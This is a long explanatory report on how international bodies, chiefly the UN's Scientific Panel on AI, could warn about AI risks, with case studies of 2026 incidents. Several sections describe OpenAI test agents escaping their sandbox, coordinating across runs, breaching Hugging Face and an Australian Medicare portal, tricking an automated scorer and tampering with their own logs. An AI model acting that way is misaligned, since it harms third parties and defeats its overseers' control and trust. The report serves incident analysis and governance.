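# International alerts and advisories on emerging AI risks

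## What is an AI risk alert, and what can the UN issue today?

An AI risk alert is a message telling governments, and sometimes the public, that a specific danger from artificial intelligence (AI) may be present or near. The sender issues it before the evidence is complete, because waiting could leave no time to act. For decades, tsunami centres have sent such alerts after undersea earthquakes, and health agencies have sent them when an unfamiliar disease appears. For AI, the closest thing the United Nations has is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), a group of 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026. The Panel writes scientific reports, and how far it could also warn the world within days or hours depends on a four-page resolution and on the working habits it has formed in its first months.

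### Four kinds of message

The word "warning" covers several kinds of message, which need very different amounts of proof. Suppose that AI agents, which are AI systems that can plan and carry out actions as well as answer questions, start breaking into hospital networks in several countries, and nobody yet knows who launched them. The company whose model the agents run on sends its national regulator a notification, which is a report from a company or a state to an authority before any public message, describing what it has found in its logs. The same evening, an international body issues an alert telling every health ministry that the intrusions are under way and that the cause is unknown.

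Two days later the ministries receive a description of how the agents get in, with a list of remote logins to close and software to update. This is an advisory, which describes a danger and sets out protective steps or options. A year later, a scientific group publishes a reviewed study of what AI agents have done to public services in general. This is an assessment, which synthesizes evidence and is not tied to one event.

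Notifications and assessments already exist for AI. In its Preliminary Report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) noted that companies placing high-risk AI systems on the European market will have to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act defines these as events in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to death, serious harm to health or similar outcomes, so the duty does not cover near misses. The Preliminary Report, which has more than 380 references, is itself an assessment.

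### From detection to response

Every warning system needs the same steps. Somebody must detect that something is wrong, and somebody must verify it, for example by checking whether the hospital intrusions are real and whether AI agents are behind them. Somebody must then assess how bad the event is and how far it could spread, which may take only an hour and fill half a page. A person or body with the authority to warn must decide to do so. The warning must reach people who can act on it, in a language they read, and those people must respond. If any step fails, the result is a missed alarm, meaning that the alert for a real danger came late or not at all.

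With AI, the early steps are the weak ones. Developers hold most of the information about their own systems, and the Panel found that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. Detection is even harder for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot see what users do with them. Verification is difficult because some models may recognise when they are being tested, and could then deliberately underperform on tests for dangerous abilities. Judging severity is also hard because most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. A health ministry in such a country would have to take an alert largely on trust.

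### What an alert might be about

An incident, such as the hospital case, is the most obvious occasion for an alert. A real incident occurred in the summer of 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A near miss, which could have caused grave harm but did not, may also justify a message, because the same conditions may exist elsewhere.

A sudden gain in capability is harder to handle because no harm has occurred yet. Test scores can rise quickly. The Panel reported that the best result on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. A jump in mathematical ability endangers nobody directly, but a similar jump in the ability to find and exploit software flaws might, and the developer would probably be the first to know. Leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain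 risk thresholds, but they set those thresholds themselves and nobody outside the companies verifies them.

Some flaws are common to many AI systems. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which summarizes the Panel's second brief, users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. Such a weakness may affect several companies' products, so a notice from one company would reach only some of the people at risk.

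In a misuse campaign, the AI may work as its makers intended, and any one case can look minor. Researchers cited by the Panel found 82 deepfakes impersonating public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. In one case, callers used a cloned voice of a sitting head of state to urge people not to vote in a primary. An alert about such a campaign must go out before polling day, and the evidence is scattered among phone companies, platforms and election officials.

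### The evidence dilemma

All of these cases raise the difficulty that the Panel called the "evidence dilemma" in its Preliminary Report, published on 1 July 2026. Policymakers can make major decisions now on limited scientific evidence, or wait for better evidence and perhaps find that it is too late to intervene.

Part of the trouble is that research takes a long time. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, said at the report's launch that studies of AI's effect on jobs take a year or two, while the technology keeps advancing, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. The Panel's own figures ran only to May, and its other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, told reporters that in this field May "already feels like a while ago".

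Tests of AI models also become less useful over time. Models may memorise the answers to public tests, and once they score almost perfectly on a test, it can no longer distinguish the most capable models from slightly weaker ones. So evidence can lag even when many people are looking for it.

Ressa answered that governing under uncertainty is normal, but that AI differs because some mistakes may be irreversible. Bengio argued for decisions that hold up across several plausible futures, including one where progress stalls and one where AI systems speed up AI research. Neither claimed the dilemma had a solution.

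The Panel had laws and policies in mind. For an alert, the time available is hours or days instead of years, which makes the dilemma sharper. But it is also a little easier to manage, because a sender can correct or withdraw an alert the next morning, which nobody can do with a licensing law. An alert can therefore reasonably require less proof than a law, though a false alarm (an alert about a danger that turns out not to exist or not to matter) can still do harm.

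In biology, for example, the Panel wrote that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but it listed the actual extent of the risk among the questions on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions. A body that speaks only when it has confident conclusions would have little to say about this risk if a worrying result appeared now.

### What the resolution allows

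The Panel's powers come from the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution A/RES/79/325, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may come from the same country or institution. Members must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and throughout their terms.

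The Panel's central task is to issue "evidence-based scientific assessments synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Under the resolution, it produces one annual summary report, "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary". The Panel presents this report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments and others discuss AI policy. The co-chairs may also update the General Assembly up to twice a year, in a session intended to hear members' views.

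Of these products, only a thematic brief, a short report on one issue, could plausibly carry an urgent message. Read strictly, the word "including" in the resolution could place the briefs inside the annual report. The Panel reads the resolution as providing for briefs in addition to the annual report. It has acted on that reading and plans to publish briefs "on pressing issues as they arise". A government that disliked a fast brief might still argue for the strict reading.

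The phrase "existing research" could limit the Panel more, because an event three days old has no research literature. The Panel can use what companies, victims and investigators have published, but the resolution does not give it a mandate to investigate.

The resolution also limits what a brief could contain by confining the Panel to the non-military domain. The Panel's Preliminary Report therefore left out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies. During a fast-moving cyberattack, nobody may know for days whether the attacker is a criminal group or an army, so the Panel could be unsure whether it is allowed to comment.

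The other limit is that the Panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". A reporter at the launch asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations were not its role, and later explained that making them would politicise its work and damage its ability to supply evidence. This limit still allows alerts, because saying that a danger may exist is a claim of fact. An advisory might also be allowed if it set out choices without picking one, since Ressa described the job as giving governments "the evidence and the options". An instruction to disconnect a particular system would not be allowed.

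The Panel is in a strong position on independence. The resolution provides only for "appropriate Secretariat support" within existing resources, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, on the UN website, states more clearly that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, coordinates the secretariat. No government has to approve a brief either, and nothing in the resolution would oblige the members to delay a short warning once they had agreed on it.

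### The "early-warning system"

On the same page, the UN describes the Panel as "an early-warning system and evidence engine". This is fair in one sense, because the Panel can warn governments about risks that are building up over years, much as a climate report does. Its July report pointed to such risks.

A system that warns of particular events needs more rules and powers, and the resolution provides almost none of them. It contains no trigger, meaning a condition fixed in advance that starts an assessment or an alert, and it sets no deadline for a brief. It doesn't require any company or state to notify the Panel of anything, or give the Panel power to demand data. Members may form working groups and "consult informally with external experts", so they can ask for information. The resolution also doesn't establish how the Panel's 40 members should make urgent decisions, or who may speak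 for them if they can't all be reached.

The Panel therefore has a mandate for scientific judgement, the middle step between detection and response, and is free to publish the result. Delivery works in practice, as the July report went to all 193 member states, according to The National. Detection and verification depend on what others choose to disclose.

The Panel's lack of a trigger has already exposed it to criticism. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) asked why the Panel had devoted its first brief, in September 2026, to the Hugging Face breach rather than another incident, and complained of its "structural opacity". A criterion published beforehand would have answered that question, though it would not have satisfied every critic. Secretary-General António Guterres drew attention to a call for states to explore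 a new institution that could, among other things, "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as dpa-AFX reported in *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Those thresholds would be the kind of trigger the Panel lacks.

The second brief, which UNIN listed on 20 November 2026, covers how countries can gain the skills, data, computing power and institutions to benefit from AI. Other topics that the Panel has named for future briefs include the environment, child safety, and AI in space and in financial markets. Some of these subjects are pressing, but a ministry official cannot tell from the label "thematic brief" how soon she needs to read one.

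The General Assembly could change this. The resolution allows it to reconsider the Panel's terms of reference at a review of UN digital policy during its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027.

### Agreement among forty people

The Panel's need for agreement matters as much as its mandate. Ressa told reporters on 1 July that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She said that forty scientists from different backgrounds who have to agree move towards the centre rather than the most alarming claim, and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result the minimum on which all of them agreed. The disclaimer in the Preliminary Report is slightly looser. It describes the text as representing "a broad consensus" and does not require any member to endorse every point.

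This rule makes sense for an annual report, because governments that distrust one another are more likely to accept findings that Russian, Chinese and American scientists have all approved, and the Panel has members from each of these countries. When applied to alerts, however, the rule predictably makes false alarms rare and missed alarms more likely, because early evidence of a new danger is nearly always contested. Ressa seemed aware of a related problem when she said that careful, hedged warnings "are quiet by nature" and lose out to louder messages.

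Consensus need not be slow by the standards of science. The Panel's members, most of whom had never worked together, wrote the Preliminary Report in about six weeks, and Ressa said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part. But six weeks is a long time if AI agents are inside hospital networks. Nobody outside the Panel knows how its members would act with only 24 hours and incomplete information, and the members may not know either.

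Individual members can speak sooner than the Panel and say more. On 23 September 2026 Bengio told the UN Security Council that the dangers of AI were "real and imminent" and called for the licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The Panel may not make that kind of recommendation. Both co-chairs openly take part in policy debates outside the Panel. In an emergency, though, a government would need to know at once whether a warning came from the Panel's 40 scientists or from one of them.

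### Two political routes

The UN can also raise an alarm without the Panel. Article 99 of the UN Charter allows the Secretary-General to bring to the Security Council any matter that they believe may threaten international peace and security. The article sets no scientific standard and does not exclude military matters, so it can apply to some subjects that the Panel must avoid. The Secretary-General needs no consensus to invoke it and could do so on the same day as a phone call reporting the risk, based on that call alone.

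The Council decides what happens after a Secretary-General invokes Article 99. Guterres invoked it in December 2023 over the war in Gaza, and two days later the United States vetoed a draft resolution demanding a ceasefire. The article is also a poor fit for most of the events described above. A jailbreak that works in a dozen languages is worth an alert to regulators and companies, but few people would call it a threat to international peace. Secretaries-General have rarely invoked the article, so invoking it sends a very strong signal, which is a reason to hesitate when the evidence is incomplete.

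The other route is a briefing to the Security Council, which any member can request. The Council first met on the risks of AI in 2023 and returned to the subject in 2024, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. France, which held the Council's rotating presidency in September 2026, called that month's meeting, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*. Besides Bengio, the Council heard Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face.

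A briefing of this kind publicly warns the governments with the most power to respond. It can also show what those governments think is missing. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for international reporting of serious safety incidents and that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for emergency response mechanisms. The United States opposed a global regulator. The meeting was late as a warning, however, because Delangue described to the Council an attack that his company had made public in July, about two months earlier.

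## How did warnings travel in the AI incidents of 2026?

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems, three days after the attack ended. OpenAI, whose agents were responsible, did not yet know it was involved. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble since late May, but no warning had reached Hugging Face. The warning took even longer in a second case, in which an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal in June and the government heard about it in September.

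### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, in a test environment that should have had no open access to the internet. OpenAI conceded in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents in separate runs left notes for one another, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

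On 5 July another alert led responders to evidence of an administrator-level break-in to an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, reported a flaw to the software's maker on 6 July, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Incident response leaders did not understand at the time what the agents' messages to one another meant. By 8 July agents were on the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

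Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and published a notice within days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts, and said that the company had informed law enforcement. At the time, the company was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer data and did not yet know which AI model was behind the attack. Its investigators had lost some time because commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack logs, as the models' safety filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The investigators switched to an open-weight model on their own machines and reported doing in hours what would usually take days.

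On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an OpenAI monitoring tool raised another alert, and within six hours responders began shutting the test down. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published the same day, described one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. The public did not know whose agent it was until OpenAI announced it on 21 July.

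More details then became public in stages. OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary in its first statement, and a week later it added that its models had also used exposed credentials for accounts on four other services. On 29 July Hugging Face published a detailed technical account, while OpenAI offered only a short list of points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). On 5 August two OpenAI employees told a security conference that the events dated back to 7 May, as Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune.

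The fullest accounts came on 26 August, when OpenAI published a 37-page report and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of how the agents had behaved. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), METR and Redwood disagreed with the common explanation, which OpenAI had given in July, that the agents broke in to steal the answers to their test. They found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's report still described the agents as looking for solutions.

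The Panel's first thematic brief followed on 21 September. That was 67 days after Hugging Face's disclosure and 26 days after the detailed reports.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events that followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament in November.

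OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. The email came 84 days after the access, or 83 if both dates are in Australian time.

The email then went unread for almost 36 hours. Staff found it in a daily check of the inbox on a Friday afternoon, began checking the flaw on the Monday, and confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September. That day the agency informed the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cybersecurity. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute found out nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who was in New York, announced the breach on 23 September. He said that OpenAI had taken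 "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

When it apologized, OpenAI explained that it had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. It accepted afterwards that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a small blog's digest of press reports and company statements. OpenAI had held back a notification until it had something closer to an assessment. In July it had done the opposite, publishing preliminary findings a day after making the connection. One difference is that in July the victim had already gone public.

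Other outsiders had trouble finding out what else had happened. US Representative Casar (2026) sent OpenAI questions on 10 August, received a reply on 31 August, and called it insufficient because the company had not released the logs he had asked for. On 9 September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) complained that the agents' activity was more extensive than OpenAI had first disclosed and included hijacking public websites. One was a German wiki. According to Fortune (2026), the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI, but would not say when.

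### Where the time went

| Interval | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| End of the breach until OpenAI connected it to its own agents | 7 days | up to 55 days |
| OpenAI's discovery until it told the victim | same day | at least 29 days |
| Victim's discovery until the public knew | a few days | 12 days |
| Public disclosure until the Panel's brief | 67 days | brief came 2 days earlier |

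In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's tools raised alerts before the attack, but the weakness was in judging how serious they were. 23 days passed between the alert of 27 June and the discovery on 20 July. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, the public learned of it within a day. Assessment was slower. The detailed reports came 41 days after the first disclosure, and the Panel took another 26 days.

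In Australia, detection was the longest delay. But the 29-day delay between OpenAI's internal record and its email would have been much easier to avoid, because by then the company knew which agency to tell and roughly what had gone wrong. The choice of inbox added a day and a half, and the government's handling added more. Bot Mutiny reports that Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, although OpenAI had offered a briefing in its email.

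No international alert could have prevented either break-in, because nobody outside OpenAI knew enough to send one. OpenAI might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by halting its tests on 27 June, or by not restarting them on 7 July. It sensibly reported a flaw to the software's maker on 6 July, but this did not protect Hugging Face, because the agents later used a different flaw.

An alert just after 16 July could still have been useful, because OpenAI's agents were active on 19 July, when they gained far-reaching control over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. If somebody had asked every AI developer on 17 July to check whether its test agents fitted Hugging Face's description, OpenAI might have searched its logs in time to stop this. But it might also have assumed it was a bystander, as it evidently did when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer.

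A notice in mid-August would have come too late to prevent the Medicare breach, but it could have led to the flaw being fixed about a month sooner, since Services Australia found it still there in September. Reacting earlier to the signs from late May might have helped more. OpenAI found the breach only because it reviewed old runs after the Hugging Face attack, and a similar review in June could have caught it within days.

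### The Panel's first brief

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* draws on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. The Panel did not investigate the incidents itself, so its paper shares the limits of those sources. Forlini reported that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July and gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts centred on that week. METR called this access an excellent precedent. However, the Panel relied mostly on OpenAI's own account of what the agents did in May and June.

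The brief's account of the facts follows these sources closely. Agents got around network restrictions, communicated across runs that should have stayed separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both companies' systems, and no human directed the individual steps. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's main argument at length. The brief argues that an ordinary AI system gives wrong answers because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands, so making it more competent usually helps. But if a capable system pursues a goal that conflicts with what its users want, which researchers call misalignment, better planning can make things worse because the system gets better at reaching the wrong goal.

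The Panel used "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer dependably steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or shut it down. It declined to estimate how likely a severe case is, or when one might occur. It added that halting this incident does not show that people will keep control of more capable agents. Not giving an estimate is defensible, since a few months of misbehaviour at one company are a poor basis for a probability, but it leaves ministers without a way to rank this danger against others.

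The Panel also made no recommendations, but it reviewed approaches from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, and presented them as options for decision-makers. It observed that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. In the Medicare case, for example, Services Australia had known about its breach for ten days when the brief came out, and OpenAI had known for at least 40, but neither had told the public.

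The brief is hard to classify among the message types used here. It concerns one event, as an alert would, but it came out after the event was over and rests on reviewed evidence, as an assessment would. Its list of options makes it resemble an advisory, but it contains little that a head of security could act on the same day.

The brief's most useful feature for anyone designing a faster procedure is how it was published. The Panel released it as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updates at the same address, with earlier versions listed below. Readers can therefore see what the Panel believed on a given date and what it later changed, so an error does less harm than it would in a final report. The haste shows in the press release, where a quotation from Panel member Qinghua Lu contains the same sentence twice. Both Common Dreams and Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions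 about the way AI models are currently trained* reprinted the repetition.

### How others received it

Secretary-General Guterres issued a statement of support on the day the brief was released and encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage, dpa-AFX reported. On the same day, 22 countries adopted a declaration on the sidelines of the General Assembly that AI must remain under human direction, an effort led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister. Governments need more than a day to negotiate such a text, so the brief probably lent it support rather than causing it.

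The press reported a document without recommendations as a set of demands. Hindustan Times wrote that the UN had called for a comprehensive review of the technology, and dpa-AFX reported in its headline that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had called for stronger safeguards. The Panel had partly encouraged this reading. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), it declared that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and Lu said that "we need to adapt existing safeguards". Reporters naturally chose those lines over the Panel's careful refusal to give a probability.

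The substantive dispute is whether the incident is evidence of misalignment, as the Panel held, or of corporate misbehaviour, as argued by Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, the critics who questioned the Panel's choice of incident. Security practitioners had offered a similarly mundane reading before the brief appeared. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws old lessons, such as isolating machines that run untrusted code and monitoring credentials, and treats only the attacker's speed and autonomy as new.

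The Panel accepted that basic security had failed but called this the "default interpretation". It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. METR and Redwood's findings partly support this concern. Better isolation would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but the lack of it does not explain why they put so much effort into tampering with logs of their own actions.

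It is much less clear how far the concern extends to AI products in everyday use. OpenAI described the incident as an outlier caused by a rare combination of circumstances, including test problems that may have been impossible to solve. It also reported that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. This is the company's own measurement, but it is a serious reason not to generalise. The Medicare agent weakens the claim that the incident was an outlier, because it broke in even though its task was to research health spending. But it was also an internal agent without the usual safeguards, so it provides little evidence about the versions that customers use.

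### Was two months fast or slow?

For science, 67 days was quick. The Panel had published its Preliminary Report only two weeks before Hugging Face's disclosure and had never written a thematic brief. Its 40 members had to agree on a contested subject, and they had no independent account of the agents' behaviour until 26 August. Had they published in July, they would probably have repeated OpenAI's explanation that the agents were trying to steal the answers. Being wrong about the motive would have been embarrassing in a study of why AI agents pursue the wrong goals. The publication date also helped the brief reach people, because heads of government were in New York and the Security Council was to meet on AI two days later.

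The Panel's brief came too late to help governments protect their own systems from the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The attack had been in the news since July. OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the main model involved by 25 July, more than eight weeks before the brief, and by early September it had a newer model, GPT-6 Astra.

The argument for waiting also applies only to the explanation of the motive, which needed METR and Redwood's work, and not to the basic warning. By 21 July both companies had publicly confirmed that AI agents under test had escaped their environment and broken into another company, and Hugging Face had advised its users what to do before it knew whose agents they were. The Panel could have published this information on half a page in July, marked the motive as unknown, and published the full brief in September as planned.

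## Who else can report or warn about AI dangers?

The half-page notice that the Panel could have published in July 2026 would have relied on facts that Hugging Face and OpenAI had volunteered. A dependable warning system must receive facts even when a company would rather not disclose them. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents. The EU has also authorized a scientific panel to formally alert regulators to a dangerous model, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. The United Nations receives no information through any of these arrangements.

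### Laws that require reports

The EU's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties, one of which, Article 73, covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run a power grid. Once the Act's rules for these systems apply, the company that puts a system on the market must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product safety rules. It must report as soon as it finds that its system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The national authority must then notify the European Commission immediately.

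Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, which covers the models behind the best-known chatbots. The Act doesn't set a deadline in days, but the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, does so for companies that choose to sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. The Code also requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches. A signatory's first report can be brief, but the company must update it at least every four weeks and file a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

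In the United States, states have acted before the federal government. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both cover developers of frontier models.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
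| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The same | "Without undue delay" |
| Code of Practice | Signatories among those providers | The same | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for cybersecurity; 10 for a death; 15 for the rest |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
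| RAISE Act | Frontier developers | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Much as in California | 72 hours |

California's definition is much narrower than the EU's. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. In the first, someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a person dies or is injured as a result. In the second, the developer loses control of a model, with the same result. The third is harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

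This definition has already excluded a major case. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that, according to California officials, the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. Nobody was hurt, so only the deception clause could plausibly have applied, because the agents had tampered with logs of their own actions. But that clause covers only deception that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. New York's shorter deadline would not change this, because its law follows California's definition closely.

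OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the breach, according to GovAI, as it did in the German wiki case. Hennis (2026) argued in a blog post for a training company, *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, that the wiki case fell below the Act's definition of a serious incident. If he is right, OpenAI reported the wiki case voluntarily, and another company could lawfully have kept it quiet.

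All of these deadlines start running only when the developer knows of or suspects an incident, a weakness that no definition would fix. OpenAI connected the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July, so a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face itself had announced the breach. The warning signs in May and June would not have triggered any deadline, because a near miss is not a serious incident under these laws.

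The Medicare case is different because OpenAI had recorded that breach by 12 August. A five-day limit like the Code's would have required a report by 17 August, more than three weeks before the company emailed Services Australia. But reports under the Code go to the EU's AI Office, and neither the Act nor the Code obliges the office to tell a government outside the EU. Australia might therefore not have been told even if OpenAI had met every deadline in the table.

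Secrecy rules limit what these authorities could share with the UN. The AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed confidentiality arrangements, but the Panel is not a regulator. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and lets officials pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised yearly summary. The Panel could use this summary for its annual report, but it would come too late for an alert.

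### Washington's request for disclosure

No federal law in the United States specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, as Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, pointed out. Two bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, commits the signatories to finding and fixing safety problems, but it sets no reporting deadline and does not require them to inform a regulator. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

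In October, Anthropic disclosed that it had given a model a practice copy of a US government form to fill in, and that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by declaring that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and a few days later it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for doing so.

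The task force uses the word "must," but it is not a regulator, and Lee and Hedlin observe that somebody would have to turn its recommendations into enforceable measures. The day after Michael's appointment, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies published practices for handling incidents during training and testing, which are also voluntary.

The practices also add another definition, for control incidents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga complained that it excludes actions an outsider caused by feeding the agent hidden instructions. He also objected that the document is written for AI laboratories, although the organisations that agents broke into were not testing any AI. A hospital or a ministry would find little in it about what to do when somebody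 else's agent gets into its systems.

### What people report voluntarily

Most of what the public knows about unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026 comes from voluntary disclosures. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published roughly 30 accounts of such actions between July and October, according to the TechRadar article, whose author counts more than 80 incidents. About half reached somebody outside the company. His firm sells protection against this kind of intrusion, so the larger number deserves some caution. GovAI, without counting incidents, similarly found that the public had learned of the recent ones from independent research and from disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

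The voluntary disclosures were often slow. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and nobody detected it for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. These delays resemble the one in Australia and suggest that OpenAI was not unusually careless. A company that runs millions of automated tests may not know what its agents did unless it goes back and checks.

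Government AI institutes are a second source of facts because they test models themselves rather than relying entirely on what developers tell them. Lee and Hedlin put the yearly budget of the UK's AI Security Institute at almost $90 million and that of its American counterpart at $15 million, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. US government reviews of new models are voluntary. An institute can therefore discover a dangerous capability before the public does, but only in models it gets to see, and it answers to its own government.

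Other organisations collect reports of harm after the fact. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to search the world's news for relevant articles and sort them. It records both incidents and hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm, including near misses. But it can only find events that journalists have already reported. On 17 July the monitor could have listed the attack on Hugging Face, but it could not have listed the Medicare breach until the prime minister announced it in September.

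The OECD's other tool, a common reporting framework published in February 2025, could be more useful to a warning system. It lists 29 items of information that a report on an AI incident might contain, seven of which are mandatory for anyone who adopts the framework. It does not oblige anyone to report. If authorities adopted it, an official in Nairobi could more easily compare a report from Brussels with one from Sacramento, which is difficult while each authority uses its own form and definition of an incident.

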